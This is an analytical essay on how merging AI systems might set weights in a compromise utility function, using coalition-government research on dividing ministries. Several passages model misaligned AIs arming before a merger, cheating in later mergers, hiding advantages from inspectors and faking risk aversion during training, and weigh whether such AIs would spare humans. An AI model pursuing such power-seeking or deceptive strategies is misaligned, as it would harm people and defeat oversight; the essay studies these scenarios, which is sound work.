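Founders can have utility functions of different shapes, and weak founders have the most to gain or lose from the difference. Suppose a weak founder has a weight of 0.01 and its partner has 0.99. Each founder's utility runs from 0, when it gets no resources, to 1, when it has all it wants. The partner's utility is linear over the whole stock of resources.

If 0.1 percent of the resources would satisfy the weak founder completely, providing them adds 0.01 to the compromise function and subtracts 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, for the partner's loss. The gain is about ten times the loss, so the merged AI satisfies the weak founder in full.

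Now suppose the goal needs 5 percent of the resources, with utility rising linearly up to that point. Satisfying it still adds 0.01 to the weighted sum, but the resources it uses now subtract 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Providing half the resources would halve both figures and still be a net loss, so the merged AI provides nothing. It would satisfy the goal only if the goal needed less than about 1 percent of the resources. To get its 5 percent, the weak founder would need a weight of nearly 0.048, almost five times what it has.

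Diminishing returns would make the result less extreme. If the expensive goal's utility rose with the square root of resources up to the 5 percent mark, the first small amounts would add enough utility to be worth allocating. The founder would get about 0.05 percent of the resources and roughly a tenth of its maximum utility.

A weak founder can therefore do very well or very badly with the same weight, depending on what it wants. Its share of resources doesn't show how well it does either, since the founder whose goal needs few resources gets everything it wants from a thousandth of the total.

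Whether the weak founder's easily satisfied goal gets any resources depends on the scale, however. If the founders measure utility in resources, fully satisfying a goal that needs 0.1 percent of them counts for only a thousandth as much as fully satisfying the partner. Each unit of resources then adds 0.01 if it goes to the weak founder and 0.99 if it goes to the partner, so the weak founder gets nothing. A founder with modest wants should therefore push for the full-range scale at least as hard as for a larger weight.

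Humans might benefit from a goal of this kind, which takes few resources to satisfy. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach. Suppose an AI with a weight of 0.05 cares about human survival only a millionth as much as about its main goal, which is linear in resources. Saving humans adds 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, to the compromise function and takes at most 10⁻⁹ from the other goals. The merged AI would save them, since the gain is at least 50 times the loss. Switching to the resource scale barely changes this result, because nearly all of this AI's utility is linear in resources. Reducing its concern for humans to a twentieth of its strength might therefore not matter. But an AI that wanted humans to have a twentieth of the universe would be unlikely to get it, because that would take far more from the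 other goals.

A strong party can also have reason to satisfy a weak party's goals that take few resources to satisfy, even if it gives those goals no weight in its utility function. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that AI developers should consider doing this for their AIs, because refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

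### Whether AIs would have diminishing returns

Because so much depends on the shape of the utility function, it would be useful to know which shapes to expect. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains diminishing returns through choices between gambles. An AI whose marginal utility from resources diminishes might take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper stresses that differences in utility reveal only preferences between gambles, so an AI with sharply diminishing returns could work just as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth.

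The shape of an AI's utility as a function of resources also depends on how the AI converts resources into what it values. If an AI values paperclips linearly and each extra unit of resources makes one more paperclip, its utility is linear in resources. If it has used up the good ore and the next paperclip takes twice as many resources, the same AI has diminishing returns to resources. An AI that wants the answer to one mathematical question may have no use for resources beyond those needed to find it.

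*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies train AIs towards the function u = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is, so that a misaligned AI would prefer modest payments to a risky rebellion. Suppose two AIs with α = 0.01 per dollar, the paper's running example, merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and have $1 million to divide. The AI with the larger weight gets ln(0.6/0.4)/0.01, or about $41, more than its partner. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the difference is still only about $460. The two AIs would therefore split the money almost evenly even if their weights exactly matched a very unequal division of power.

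If an AI of this kind merged with a linear partner instead, it would be like the founder with the cheap goal, but more extreme. With a weight of 0.01 on the full-range scale and $1 trillion to divide, it would receive about $1,800, enough for practically everything it wants.

Whether AIs will have such preferences is uncertain. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes instilling them, which gives no reason to expect them by default. It cites an experiment in which training the language model GPT-4o on only 32 examples led it to make risk-averse choices. In other, initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high stakes, though these were hypothetical. The paper also notes that an AI that places high utility on vast resources might fake risk aversion during training, and that ordinary training may push AIs towards such ambitions.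 Perhaps these ambitious AIs are the most likely to end up dividing a large part of the universe, so it would be unwise to rely on the utility curves that produce moderate splits.

### Securing a chosen share

Founders who want a particular division could try to work out which weights would produce it. With square-root utilities, a 60/40 split needs weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. With linear utilities and a uniform resource, no weights will guarantee that split, because equal weights leave the merged AI indifferent between all divisions and unequal weights give everything to one founder. Even when suitable weights exist, the division may not last. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights in every state of the world. If someone invents a cheaper way to make thumbtacks,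 the founders' shares will change even though the weights are fixed.

A lottery avoids the problem. The founders build a successor that pursues only paperclips with probability 0.6 and only thumbtacks with probability 0.4. They don't need a common scale for their utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) claims the same advantage for averaging people's probabilities of choosing each option instead of their utilities. The founders must hold the draw before they merge, because a merged AI with linear utilities and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would skip it and make paperclips. The drawback is that one goal gets nothing. Founders with linear utilities don't mind this risk, but those with square-root utilities do. The lottery gives them expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while a guaranteed 60/40 division gives them about 0.77 and 0.63. The founders would also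 need a binding commitment, because the loser has a strong reason to back out after the draw.

The founders could instead reserve 60 percent of all resources for paperclips and 40 percent for thumbtacks. This is easy to understand and protects goals that need many resources as well as those that need few, but it loses some of the efficiency they merged to gain. Suppose Earth's ore can make 10 tonnes of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks, and Andromeda's can make 2 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. Dividing the ore in each place 60/40 yields 7.2 tonnes of paperclips and 4.8 of thumbtacks. Using each place's ore for what it makes best yields 10 of each. A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would choose this second option, so linear utilities don't always lead to a winner-takes-all result when resources differ. The founders could recover the loss by trading their reserved ore, but that would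 mean going back to trading instead of relying on the merger.

The most elegant solution is to build the curve into the compromise rule. If the merged AI maximises 0.6 log U₁ + 0.4 log U₂, where each U is a founder's gain above an agreed zero point, it divides the resource 60/40 even though both utilities are linear. Multiplying U₁ by ten only adds a constant to this sum, so the choice of units no longer affects the division, though the choice of zero point now does.

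The logarithmic rule isn't a weighted sum, so it can't satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose the merged AI can either give each of two founders 50 units of utility for certain or toss a coin that gives one founder 110 and the other 10. Each founder expects 60 from the toss and prefers it. An AI that maximises the expected value of the logarithmic rule refuses, which violates the Pareto condition, because the rule counts the loss to the founder who gets 10 more heavily than the gain to the one who gets 110. The founders could tell the AI to apply the logarithms to their expected utilities instead, and it would accept the toss. But then it would no longer rank gambles by its own expected utility, and after the coin left one founder badly off, it might prefer to toss again.

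### Influence over policy

Ministries are much more like resources than weights. They are limited in number, one party's gain is another's loss, and holding them is worth something in itself. The closest thing in coalition politics to a weight is a party's influence over policy, meaning how far government decisions move towards what it wants when the partners disagree. Political scientists study that influence through laws and coalition agreements, and a list of ministers is an unreliable guide to it. A small party that cares mainly about one law may accept a single minor post and get nearly everything it wanted. When Yair Golan's Democrats settled for four ministries, not including justice, in Israel's 2026 coalition talks, nobody could tell from the count alone whether they had made a good deal.

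Even the government's policies wouldn't reveal the weights. Suppose one partner wants a 20 percent tax, the other wants 30 percent, and the government acts as if it gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from the policy, the government sets the tax at 24 percent. If dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, it sets the tax at 20 percent, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the junior partner had no weight.

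The slope of 0.71 therefore does not estimate a weight that could go into a compromise utility function. At most, the coalition record could support a prediction that AIs would look for weights, or some other rule, that gave each a share of resources roughly in line with its power. But an AI with a goal that takes few resources would have no reason to want that, because it would do better to give up most of its share in return for a guarantee that the merged AI will meet the goal.

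## Repeated elections and reputations

Coalition parties usually expect to face another election and to need partners again afterwards. Two AIs that merge permanently would expect neither, so it matters how much of the human pattern depends on these expectations. Under standard bargaining theory, extra seats shouldn't bring a party extra ministries unless they change its pivotality. But that theory assumes bargaining starts after the election. Carroll and Cox point out that parties can strike a deal before the campaign, and that allies who do so have a reason to reward seats with ministries.

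### How a pact rewards campaign effort

Before the Portuguese elections of 1979 and 1980, the parties of the Democratic Alliance announced they would campaign together and, if they won, govern together. After winning, they said they would divide the ministries in proportion to the seats each had contributed, and they did.

Carroll and Cox model this kind of arrangement in four stages:

1. The parties decide whether to form a pact. Its members agree on a rule for dividing ministries.
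2. Each party chooses how much effort to put into the campaign. Effort wins seats but is costly.
3. The election determines how many seats each party has.
4. If the pact's members have a majority, they form a government and apply their rule. If not, the pact lapses and the parties bargain in the usual way.

The rule mixes seats with bargaining power:

share of ministries = α × share of the coalition's seats + (1 − α) × share from ordinary bargaining

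The members choose a number α between 0 and 1. At 1 they follow Gamson's law exactly, and at 0 they ignore seats except where they affect which parties are pivotal. If a party supplies two thirds of the coalition's seats but would get half the ministries by ordinary bargaining, an α of 0.5 gives it about 58 percent of the ministries.

In Carroll and Cox's main example, two small parties ally against a large one. Either the large party wins a majority and takes every ministry, or the allies govern together. The allies are equally strong, so ordinary bargaining would give each of them half the ministries. The ministries are worth 1 in total, and each ally's payoff is its expected share minus the cost of its campaign, which is half the square of its effort.

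| α | Effort of each ally | Effort of the large party | Allies' chance of a majority | Payoff to each ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 | 0.398 | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.387 | 0.594 | 0.248 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.352 | 0.691 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.337 | 0.719 | 0.254 |

With α at 0, an ally gets half the ministries whenever the alliance wins, regardless of how many seats it contributed. Each ally bears the full burden of its own campaign but gets only half the benefit, so both campaign too little. With α at 1, an ally that campaigns harder also gets a larger share of the ministries. Both allies more than double their effort, the large party cuts back a little, and the alliance's chance of a majority rises from 50 to 72 percent. The burden of extra campaigning eventually outweighs the benefit, so the best α is about 0.9, although the payoff hardly changes between 0.8 and 1.

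The example shows why allies might choose a proportional rule, but it can't show them accepting an unequal split, because the two allies are identical and each expects half the ministries whatever α is. When allies differ, raising α also shifts ministries from one to the other. Suppose the chances of winning stayed as in the table but one ally expected to supply only a third of the alliance's seats. It would expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the ministries under ordinary bargaining, which ignores seats, and 0.719 × ⅓ = 0.24 under strict proportionality, before accounting for the extra campaigning. It would therefore do slightly better under ordinary bargaining. Carroll and Cox acknowledge that whether everyone gains depends partly on how far the members' seats and bargaining power diverge.

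Another reason to form a pact is that it guarantees its members a place in government if they win. Without one, either small party might lose its natural partner to a coalition with the large party. But this guarantee is worth having at any α. In the model, only the wish to encourage effort gives allies a reason to reward seats.

### Divisions with and without a pact

If this theory is right, parties' shares of ministries should match their shares of seats more closely in governments formed from a pact. Carroll and Cox tested this on 144 parties in 47 majority coalition governments, drawn from 27 countries between 1997 and 2005. They counted a pact only if the parties had made a public commitment before the election, such as a promise to govern together or a comprehensive joint platform. Of the 144 parties, 38 were in governments formed from a pact. A second dataset covers 683 parties in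 fourteen West European countries from 1945 to 2000, and 40 of those parties were in such governments.

The next table gives the estimates. Carroll and Cox measure pivotality by a party's share of the coalition's voting weight. The figures for seats and pivotality are the extra percentage points of ministries associated with one more percentage point of the coalition's seats or voting weight.

| | Seats | Pivotality | Being formateur |
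|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries, no public pact | 0.49 | 0.38 | +6 points |
| 27 countries, public pact | 0.96 | 0.03 | −3 points |
| Western Europe, no public pact | 0.64 | 0.25 | −3 points |
| Western Europe, public pact | 1.17 | −0.16 | −2 points |

With a public pact, the estimated effect of a party's share of coalition seats on its share of ministries is statistically indistinguishable from one-for-one, and neither pivotality nor being formateur brings a significant gain. Without a pact, seats and pivotality both matter. In the 44/34/22 parliament, A supplies two thirds of the seats in its coalition with C but is no more pivotal than C. Leaving aside any effect of being formateur, the estimates for the 27 countries give A about 54 percent of the ministries without a public pact and 68 percent with one.

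Parties in countries where pacts are formed might also happen to prefer proportional divisions. To check, Carroll and Cox looked separately at France, Germany and Italy, which have had governments both with and without pacts. In all three, governments that came from a pact divided ministries more closely in line with parties' seats, and less closely in line with their pivotality, than other governments in the same country, although some of these differences are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The comparison can't rule out that parties which trust each other are more likely both to sign pacts and to divide ministries proportionally.

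A bigger difficulty is that seats matter a good deal even without a public pact. In the West European data, 94 percent of the parties were in governments without one, and the figure for seats is still 0.64. Carroll and Cox suggest that some of these parties had made pacts that they never clearly announced. This may be true, but it is hard to check, and any other cause of proportionality would also make seats matter in these governments. The theory therefore explains an unusually exact form of Gamson's law in a small group of governments better than it explains the approximate form in the rest.

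Carroll and Cox also mention laboratory experiments that test Gamson's law against the standard bargaining models. The results mostly favour the bargaining models. If the players had no campaign effort to encourage, this fits Carroll and Cox's theory and suggests that people who bargain without a campaign don't simply default to proportional shares.

### Why parties keep their promises

A pact can encourage allies to campaign only if they believe they will apply its rule after the election. By then, a party that would do better under ordinary bargaining has a reason to break the pact. The coalition may even have a majority without one of its members. If the pact awards ministries for seats won, this surplus member is due some, and its partners could expel it and share them.

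Carroll and Cox's answer is that parties trade votes with one another all the time, in elections and in parliament, and a party that breaks one promise loses later trades. Suppose breaking a promise would bring a party an immediate gain of 10, and its partners would then deny it deals worth 3 after every later election. If p is the chance each time that the relationship continues to another election, the expected loss is

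3p + 3p² + 3p³ + … = 3p/(1 − p)

This exceeds 10 when p is above 10/13, or about 0.77. At lower values, breaking the promise pays.

Repeated elections make a proportional rule possible, but Carroll and Cox concede that they could also support many other kinds of behaviour, since parties could punish departures from equal division, or from almost any other arrangement, in the same way. They consider trading campaign effort for ministries a natural arrangement among the possible ones. So reputation explains why the allies keep to their rule, but not why the rule rewards seats, which has to be explained by the wish to encourage effort.

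Tavits (2008), in *The Role of Parties' Past Behavior in Coalition Formation*, examined coalitions in eastern and western Europe from 1950 to 2006. When a coalition broke up because of conflict between partners, or because one party withdrew, the parties in conflict were less likely to govern together again. Further tests suggested that this was because former partners punished defectors. The defectors lost credibility only with the parties they had let down.

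A party that leaves a coalition can still find new partners. In November 1994, Ireland's Labour Party left its coalition with Fianna Fáil over a judicial appointment, then joined Fine Gael and Democratic Left in a replacement government. However, other parties may have thought Labour had good reason to leave, in which case they had nothing to punish.

Limited punishment may be enough to deter defection in a parliament with only a few plausible partners. According to *Dissolvers, disputers, and defectors* (2011), West European parties that left coalitions, dissolved parliament early or got into disputes that ended governments were generally no better off afterward, and usually worse off. Some of them may have been in trouble already, which would make breaking up look more harmful than it was. Voters don't reliably punish breakups. *Serious Conflicts with Benign Outcomes* (So, 2023) finds that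 junior partners tend to gain votes when a cabinet falls over a policy conflict for which they were responsible. A junior partner that leaves on principle may therefore face punishment mainly from its former partners.

### If the AIs merge only once

Suppose that two AIs merge and that neither they nor their successor will ever make another such deal. The expected loss from a ruined reputation is zero, as in the formula above when p is 0. If the two AIs keep their promises, something else must bind them, such as a technical means of commitment.

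Merging also removes the reason for rewarding contributions. The allies Carroll and Cox describe remain separate parties, and each can leave the hard work to the other. A merged AI puts all its resources into pursuing the compromise function, so giving one founder a larger weight won't make it work harder. A larger weight also can't encourage a founder to acquire power it already brought to the negotiations.

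Without the campaign, Carroll and Cox's model would predict a division based on how pivotal each party is. Two AIs are equally pivotal in a merger, because neither can merge without the other, so this would favour an equal division. The stronger AI might still get more by pointing out how well it would do without a deal. But seats count in a pact for a different reason, so the coalition record on pacts would not be evidence that the stronger AI would get more this way.

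### Building up power before the merger

An AI that expects power to determine its weight in the merged utility function has a reason to acquire more power before the merger. Similar behaviour is useful in an electoral pact because a party's campaigning helps its partner as well as itself. An AI preparing to merge might instead build weapons, which increase its weight only by making it more dangerous to its partner.

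Suppose two AIs have 50 units of resources each and can convert any part of them into weapons, which have no other use. They will then pool what is left and divide it by a rule like the one in Carroll and Cox, with α as the part that depends on each AI's share of the weapons. The rest they divide equally. If one AI spends g on weapons and the other spends h, the first receives

(α × g/(g + h) + (1 − α) × ½) × (100 − g − h)

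When each AI spends 50α/(1 + α) units on weapons, neither can gain by changing only its own spending. If α is 0, they build no weapons and get 50 units each. If α is 0.5, each spends about 17 and ends up with 33. If α is 1, meaning weapons alone determine the division, each spends 25 and ends up with 25. The AIs divide the pool equally in every case, so the weapons only shrink it, by a third when α is 0.5 and by half when α is 1. Raising α hurts both AIs because each is trying to take resources from the other, whereas in the election it helped the allies because their effort took ministries from a rival.

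People who discuss AI mergers disagree about whether anything like this would happen. One view is that the AIs would account for a potential arms race when they bargain. If the paperclip AI could build a weapon that would destroy half of everything the thumbtack AI values, both can work out how much bargaining power the weapon would give it. They can then give paperclips the extra weight now and leave the weapon unbuilt. On this view, an AI's weight depends on the power it could acquire, so it gains nothing more by actually acquiring that power.

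The example partly supports this. Both AIs can foresee that a race would leave them with 25 units each, so each would do better with an immediate merger that gave it anything over 25, such as 50 each. If they can predict the race and complete the merger before either builds a weapon, they have no reason to race.

But they also have to be unable to arm while they are making the deal, and a merger may take time to build and verify. If the weights depend on the weapons each AI has when the merger is completed, each is again tempted to arm. The temptation is extreme in the example, because when neither AI has any weapons, one that buys a single unit becomes entitled to the whole of α. Fixing the weights at signing doesn't help if an AI can arm afterwards and then threaten to walk away unless its partner agrees to better terms. Merging on terms that account for the arms race therefore requires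 some of the binding commitment that the merger was supposed to provide.

Secrets are another obstacle. An AI might claim to have a hidden advantage and ask for more weight, but proving the claim to its partner might destroy the advantage. The partner could commit in advance to giving it more weight if an inspection confirms the claim. That would help, but the partner would already know from the claim that there is something to look for, and the hidden advantage might be a way of cheating during inspections. A weak AI could also exaggerate its arsenal, or drag out the talks while it builds one. An inspector that both sides trusted completely would solve most of these problems, though making one might be nearly as hard as building the merged AI.

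It's also unclear whether the AIs could negotiate early enough. An AI that expects to meet powerful strangers, as in Alexander's story of Earth and Andromeda, may arm long before it has anyone to bargain with. Even if a later bargain prevents a war, it can't recover the resources both sides have already spent on arming.

Economists have studied similar problems among states and other rivals. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) analyses bargainers who can spend on "guns", which improve their payoff from a conflict but reduce what there is to divide. It compares bargaining rules that give different weight to those conflict payoffs. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to rivals who can also gain by trading with each other, and finds that rules which respond more strongly to the payoffs from war lead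 to more arming and more waste. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what war would give them, always leads to some arming, but at least one of the other rules supports peace without arms when the gains from trade are large enough.

This is moderately encouraging for AIs that have a lot to gain from merging. Both would benefit from a rule under which weapons counted for little, but they would have to agree on it before arming, because an AI that already had the larger arsenal would want weapons to count.

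Making peace easier can even backfire. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) describes war as the punishment for getting into a dispute. In the paper's model, unmediated peace talks make war less likely if each side's strength is fixed. But talks also make arming less risky, and once both sides respond to that, they lead to more war overall. A certain form of third-party mediation avoids this problem and keeps arming as low as possible. The option to merge might work like unmediated talks, since an AI that is confident of a settlement has less to fear from provoking its rival.

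Good reasoning doesn't guarantee peace either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to fight. Unless war is very cheap or very expensive, there is some chance of war in every period, even though each country does the best it can given what the others do. These countries can't merge, which may be an important difference, but AIs would be in much the same position before a merger became possible.

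The argument that AIs will account for a possible arms race in their agreement, instead of having one, is therefore good for AIs that meet on even terms, can see what the other has, and can make binding commitments quickly. An arms race looks quite likely if they spend a long time as rivals before they can do those things.

### When more mergers will follow

Reputation could still matter if many AIs merged in stages, because others might refuse to deal with an AI that had cheated in an earlier merger. If AIs planned to merge after defeating a common rival, each one's effort against the rival would help the others. Until they merged, they would therefore also have a reason to reward contributions, much as the allied parties Carroll and Cox describe do.

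The human form of punishment would work badly here, though. Tavits found that the parties that punish a defector are the ones it let down. A founder that has handed all its assets to a dishonest successor will have no later deal to refuse. Other AIs would have to do the punishing, and human parties outside a broken coalition don't seem to punish defectors much. AIs might be stricter, since an agent about to give up its independence has more reason to study a partner's record than a party that can leave a coalition at any time. They would also have to decide whether a founder's record is evidence of how a successor with different goals would behave.

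The incentive to cheat grows as the mergers proceed. If sixteen equally powerful AIs merge in pairs until one is left, the process takes four rounds. An AI that cheats in the first round can take its partner's sixteenth of the total power, but it risks being excluded from three later mergers. In the last round, each of the two remaining blocs could take the other's half and has no later mergers to lose. If everyone expects cheating in the last round, the threat of being excluded from it does little to deter cheating in the third, and the same reasoning can weaken deterrence in the earlier rounds. Political parties mostly avoid this problem because they don't know which election will be their last, whereas AIs could tell which merger was the last by counting the remaining blocs.

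Foreseeing a betrayal doesn't necessarily stop agents from joining forces either. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models an authoritarian state in which three agents share the spoils of office according to their power, and any two can combine to try to remove the third. Two of them may do so even though both foresee that they will turn on each other if they succeed. Their partnership is a temporary alliance, not a merger, but AIs that couldn't yet bind themselves could form only temporary alliances.

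## Voters and party factions as judges of the deal

Carroll and Cox's theory of campaign effort leaves a lot unexplained, because most coalition governments form without a public pact and still divide ministries roughly by seats. In one later theory, party leaders divide ministries this way because voters will judge the result. In another, they do so because their own members of parliament could bring down the deal.

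### A division that voters can count

Martin and Vanberg's *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2020) starts from the fact that most voters pay little attention to coalition talks. Voters can see how many ministries their party got, though, and earlier research cited in the paper found that people expect a party's share of the ministries to match its relative size. Voters have a much harder time telling which party got its way on a technical question such as how to regulate electricity prices.

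In Martin and Vanberg's model, two parties divide two goods. The "simple" good, such as the number of ministries, is easy to observe. Only close observers can assess the "complex" good, such as the details of policy. Each party wants as much support as possible and has two kinds of supporters. Attentive supporters, such as activists and interest groups, notice both goods, and their support rises with each, though at a diminishing rate. The more numerous inattentive supporters notice only the simple good and compare it with a benchmark, such as the party's share of the coalition's seats. Many of them leave if the party falls short, but few reward it for getting more.

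In a simplified example with made-up numbers, parties A and B have equal numbers of seats, but A has better alternative partners and could hold out for 64 percent of everything. A party gains one unit of support for each percentage point of either good it receives, and loses one unit for each percentage point its share of the ministries falls below one half.

| | A's share of ministries | A's share of policy detail | Support for A | Support for B |
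|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods follow bargaining strength | 64% | 64% | 128 | 58 |
| Ministries follow seats | 50% | 85% | 135 | 65 |

In the first deal, B gets 36 points of each good but loses 14 units of support because it is 14 points short of half the ministries. It therefore gains by trading 21 points of policy detail for those 14 points of ministries, which leaves both parties 7 units better off. With the ministries split evenly, both parties gain as long as A gets between 78 and 92 percent of the policy detail. They would not give B more than half the ministries, because A would lose two units from the next point and B would gain only one.

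Martin and Vanberg's argument doesn't depend on who makes the first offer or on any other bargaining rule, but it does require the two parties' supporters to judge the deal by compatible standards. If each party's supporters expected 60 percent of the ministries, no division could satisfy both groups. Martin and Vanberg leave that case to later work.

### Looking for the hidden payment

The theory predicts that parties will receive ministries in proportion to their seats, and they roughly do (the slope is 0.79 in Martin and Vanberg's data). It also predicts that a party whose bargaining power exceeds its share of ministries will get something less visible in return. Martin and Vanberg looked for that compensation in 5,910 ministerial posts in 308 governments. They examined which party controlled each ministry and how much harm each party could expect from the ministries it didn't control.

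They call this potential harm policy risk. It is high when a partner with very different views runs a ministry that deals with something the party cares about. Using coded election manifestos, Martin and Vanberg estimated each party's position and priorities in six areas:

- economic regulation and state services
- traditional morality
- the environment
- internationalism and European integration
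- social cohesion and national identity
- conflict and military power

For each of the six policy areas, Martin and Vanberg took every ministry responsible for it and measured the distance between the party's position and that of the minister's party. They multiplied each distance by the area's importance to the party and averaged the results across the ministries. Suppose four ministries share economic policy, the economy matters 1.5 times as much as usual to a party, and its partner is 8 points away from it. If the partner runs one of the four ministries and the party runs the rest, the party's economic risk is 1.5 × 8 ÷ 4 = 3. If the partner runs three, it is 9. Martin and Vanberg then added up the risks for the six areas and divided the total by the number of ministries the partners held, to compare parties that had given up different numbers of posts.

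To measure bargaining power, they used a statistical model of government formation to estimate each party's chance of getting into some other government, then divided that by the sum of all the partners' chances. A party's shortfall is its bargaining power minus its share of the ministries.

In the Dutch government of 2012–2017, the liberal VVD supplied 52 percent of the coalition's seats and the social democratic PvdA 48 percent, and each got seven of the fourteen posts. But the VVD had 64 percent of the bargaining power, which would have entitled it to nine. Of the 3,432 ways to split the posts evenly, the one they chose was among the best 20 percent for the VVD and the worst 15 percent for the PvdA. The economy was by far their most divisive issue, and the VVD held five of the eight posts that dealt with it.

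Across all 910 parties in the data, a shortfall of 10 percentage points in a party's share of ministries relative to its bargaining power is associated with about 0.54 fewer units of policy risk (coefficient −5.449, standard error 0.717). Because these units are hard to interpret on their own, Martin and Vanberg compare two parties that each hold about half the ministries, one with bargaining power 31 points above its share and the other 31 points below. The weaker party's predicted risk is over 50 percent higher. The relationship is statistically significant and in the expected direction in about 90 percent of the governments, but it runs the other way in a few.

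Moderate parties might produce this result without any hidden payment, because a party in the ideological centre can join many governments and has less to fear from whoever runs the other ministries. Martin and Vanberg control for each party's distance from the coalition's average position, and get similar results when they measure bargaining power with the Banzhaf index, which ignores ideology. Their measure of risk is cruder because it treats all the ministries responsible for an area as equally important. In the Dutch case, the PvdA's finance ministry counts for no more than the VVD's housing ministry. A party that gave up several minor economic posts to get finance might have made a better deal than its score suggests.

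### Voters or a norm of fairness

Parties might instead divide ministries in proportion to their seats because they think this is fair, as Luca Verzichelli argued in 2008, or because proportionality is an obvious point to agree on. Martin and Vanberg point out that neither explanation gives parties a reason to treat visible and hidden goods differently. If leaders believed in proportional rewards, they wouldn't offset a proportional division of posts by giving the stronger party a better set of ministries.

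This is good evidence against a norm that covers the whole deal, but a narrower norm could produce the same pattern. Leaders might divide the number of posts in proportion to seats out of habit, to avoid a quarrel, and then bargain hard over who gets which post. The stronger party would still get the better ministries, even if no voter counted the posts. Martin and Vanberg studied the bargains and left voters' behaviour to future research. It would be useful to test whether the hidden concessions are smaller where voters know more about policy, a possibility Martin and Vanberg raise.

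There is some evidence that voters judge a coalition party's success by visible posts such as ministries. *The Cost of Coalition Compromise*, which covers 11 European democracies between 1966 and 2002, finds that junior partners do better at the next election if they hold the ministry most important to their platform. If they don't hold it, having more ministries helps. A green party that gets the environment ministry may therefore not need to worry much about how many ministries it holds in total.

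### What governing costs a junior partner

Party leaders have reason to fear those judgements. In New Zealand's 2020 election, Labour gained 13 percentage points and won a majority alone, while its coalition partner New Zealand First lost all nine of its seats. In Good Authority's *Across Europe, coalition governments are hurting political parties that join them*, the political scientists Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon report that junior partners lost an average of 17 percent of the vote at the next election compared with senior partners, based on 219 elections in 28 European countries between 1972 and 2017. This presumably means 17 percent of their own votes, since many junior partners don't have 17 percent of the electorate to lose. Other scholars quote about 6 percent from the same research, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

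Klüver and Spoon argue that junior coalition partners tend to lose votes because they can't carry out many of their promises and voters struggle to tell them apart from the prime minister's party. The German Free Democrats campaigned on a major tax reform in 2009, joined the government, never enacted the reform, and lost all their seats in parliament at the next election. David Fortunato adds that voters see compromise as weakness and tend to think junior partners compromise more.

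Party members seem to react too. In data on the German states from 1990 to 2023, Debus, Imre and Bäck find that junior partners lose significantly more members than parties that govern alone, and that governing parties have fewer members when the partners are further apart on economic policy.

Junior partners try to limit the damage. Nonnemacher and Spoon (2025), in *Overcoming the cost of governance*, used European Parliament votes from 1999 to 2009 to show that junior partners break with the prime minister's party there more often as conflict in their coalition at home increases. A party can also support a minority government without joining it. PoliSciData's *Why Declared Supporters Win Votes and Contracted Supporters Don’t* summarises research on 563 parties in 304 elections, which found that parties giving informal support did better than junior partners. Parties with a written support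 agreement did not, apparently because voters notice a formal agreement more. This fits Martin and Vanberg's view that what voters can easily see matters most, although survey research suggests that dissatisfied voters punish support parties about as much as junior partners.

A party that expects to lose votes by governing should demand more for joining, because its disagreement point is often a place in opposition, where it would expect to do better with voters. Shane Martin has suggested that small parties may ask for a larger share of the ministries for this reason, which could account for some of the small-party bonus. The loss should be measured against opposition parties rather than senior partners, since a small party usually can't choose to be the senior partner. Klüver and Spoon find that opposition parties gain only 3 percent more votes than junior partners on average. This difference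 justifies only a modest extra demand, and a small party can win it only if the others can't easily replace it.

Governing may not cause all of the vote loss that follows it. Parties often enter government after an unusually good election, and would probably have lost some of those votes anyway. Party leaders may therefore overestimate how many votes governing loses them, but they would still bargain based on that estimate. The belief that governing loses votes is common enough that some people favour inviting populist parties into government because it might reduce their support (LSE, 2021).

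### Factions that can block a majority

Martin and Vanberg treat each party as a single negotiator, but members of parliament vote individually. In the first ballot for German chancellor in 2025, any 13 members of Friedrich Merz's coalition could defeat him by withholding their votes.

In *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, Cox (2021) builds this possibility into a model of government formation. His two main assumptions are that no actor has a structural advantage in the negotiations, such as an exclusive right to make offers, and that everyone who can deprive the coalition of its majority, including actors within a party, must take part.

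A made-up example shows how such assumptions can lead to roughly proportional shares. Party A has 40 seats in a parliament of 100, and party B has 20. Their coalition can lose nine votes and keep its majority, so any ten of its members can block it. Suppose A consists of four factions of ten members each and B of two such factions. Each party's leader can also block the coalition by withdrawing the party. Eight actors must therefore agree, and if they have equal bargaining power, each gets an eighth of the ministries. A's leader and factions together get 62.5 percent and B's get 37.5 percent, compared with 67 and 33 percent under a strictly proportional split.

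Seats matter because a large party can contain more factions that can block the deal. The small-party bonus arises because every party has one leader, whatever its size. In effect, this coalition divides 75 percent of the ministries by seats and 25 percent equally. Bormann and colleagues' estimates for postwar Western Europe, which use a formula based on Cox's model, are almost the same, at 76 and 25 percent. The match is not independent support for the theory, because the example could have used factions of a different size. With factions of twenty, the coalition would divide 60 percent of the ministries by seats and 40 percent equally.

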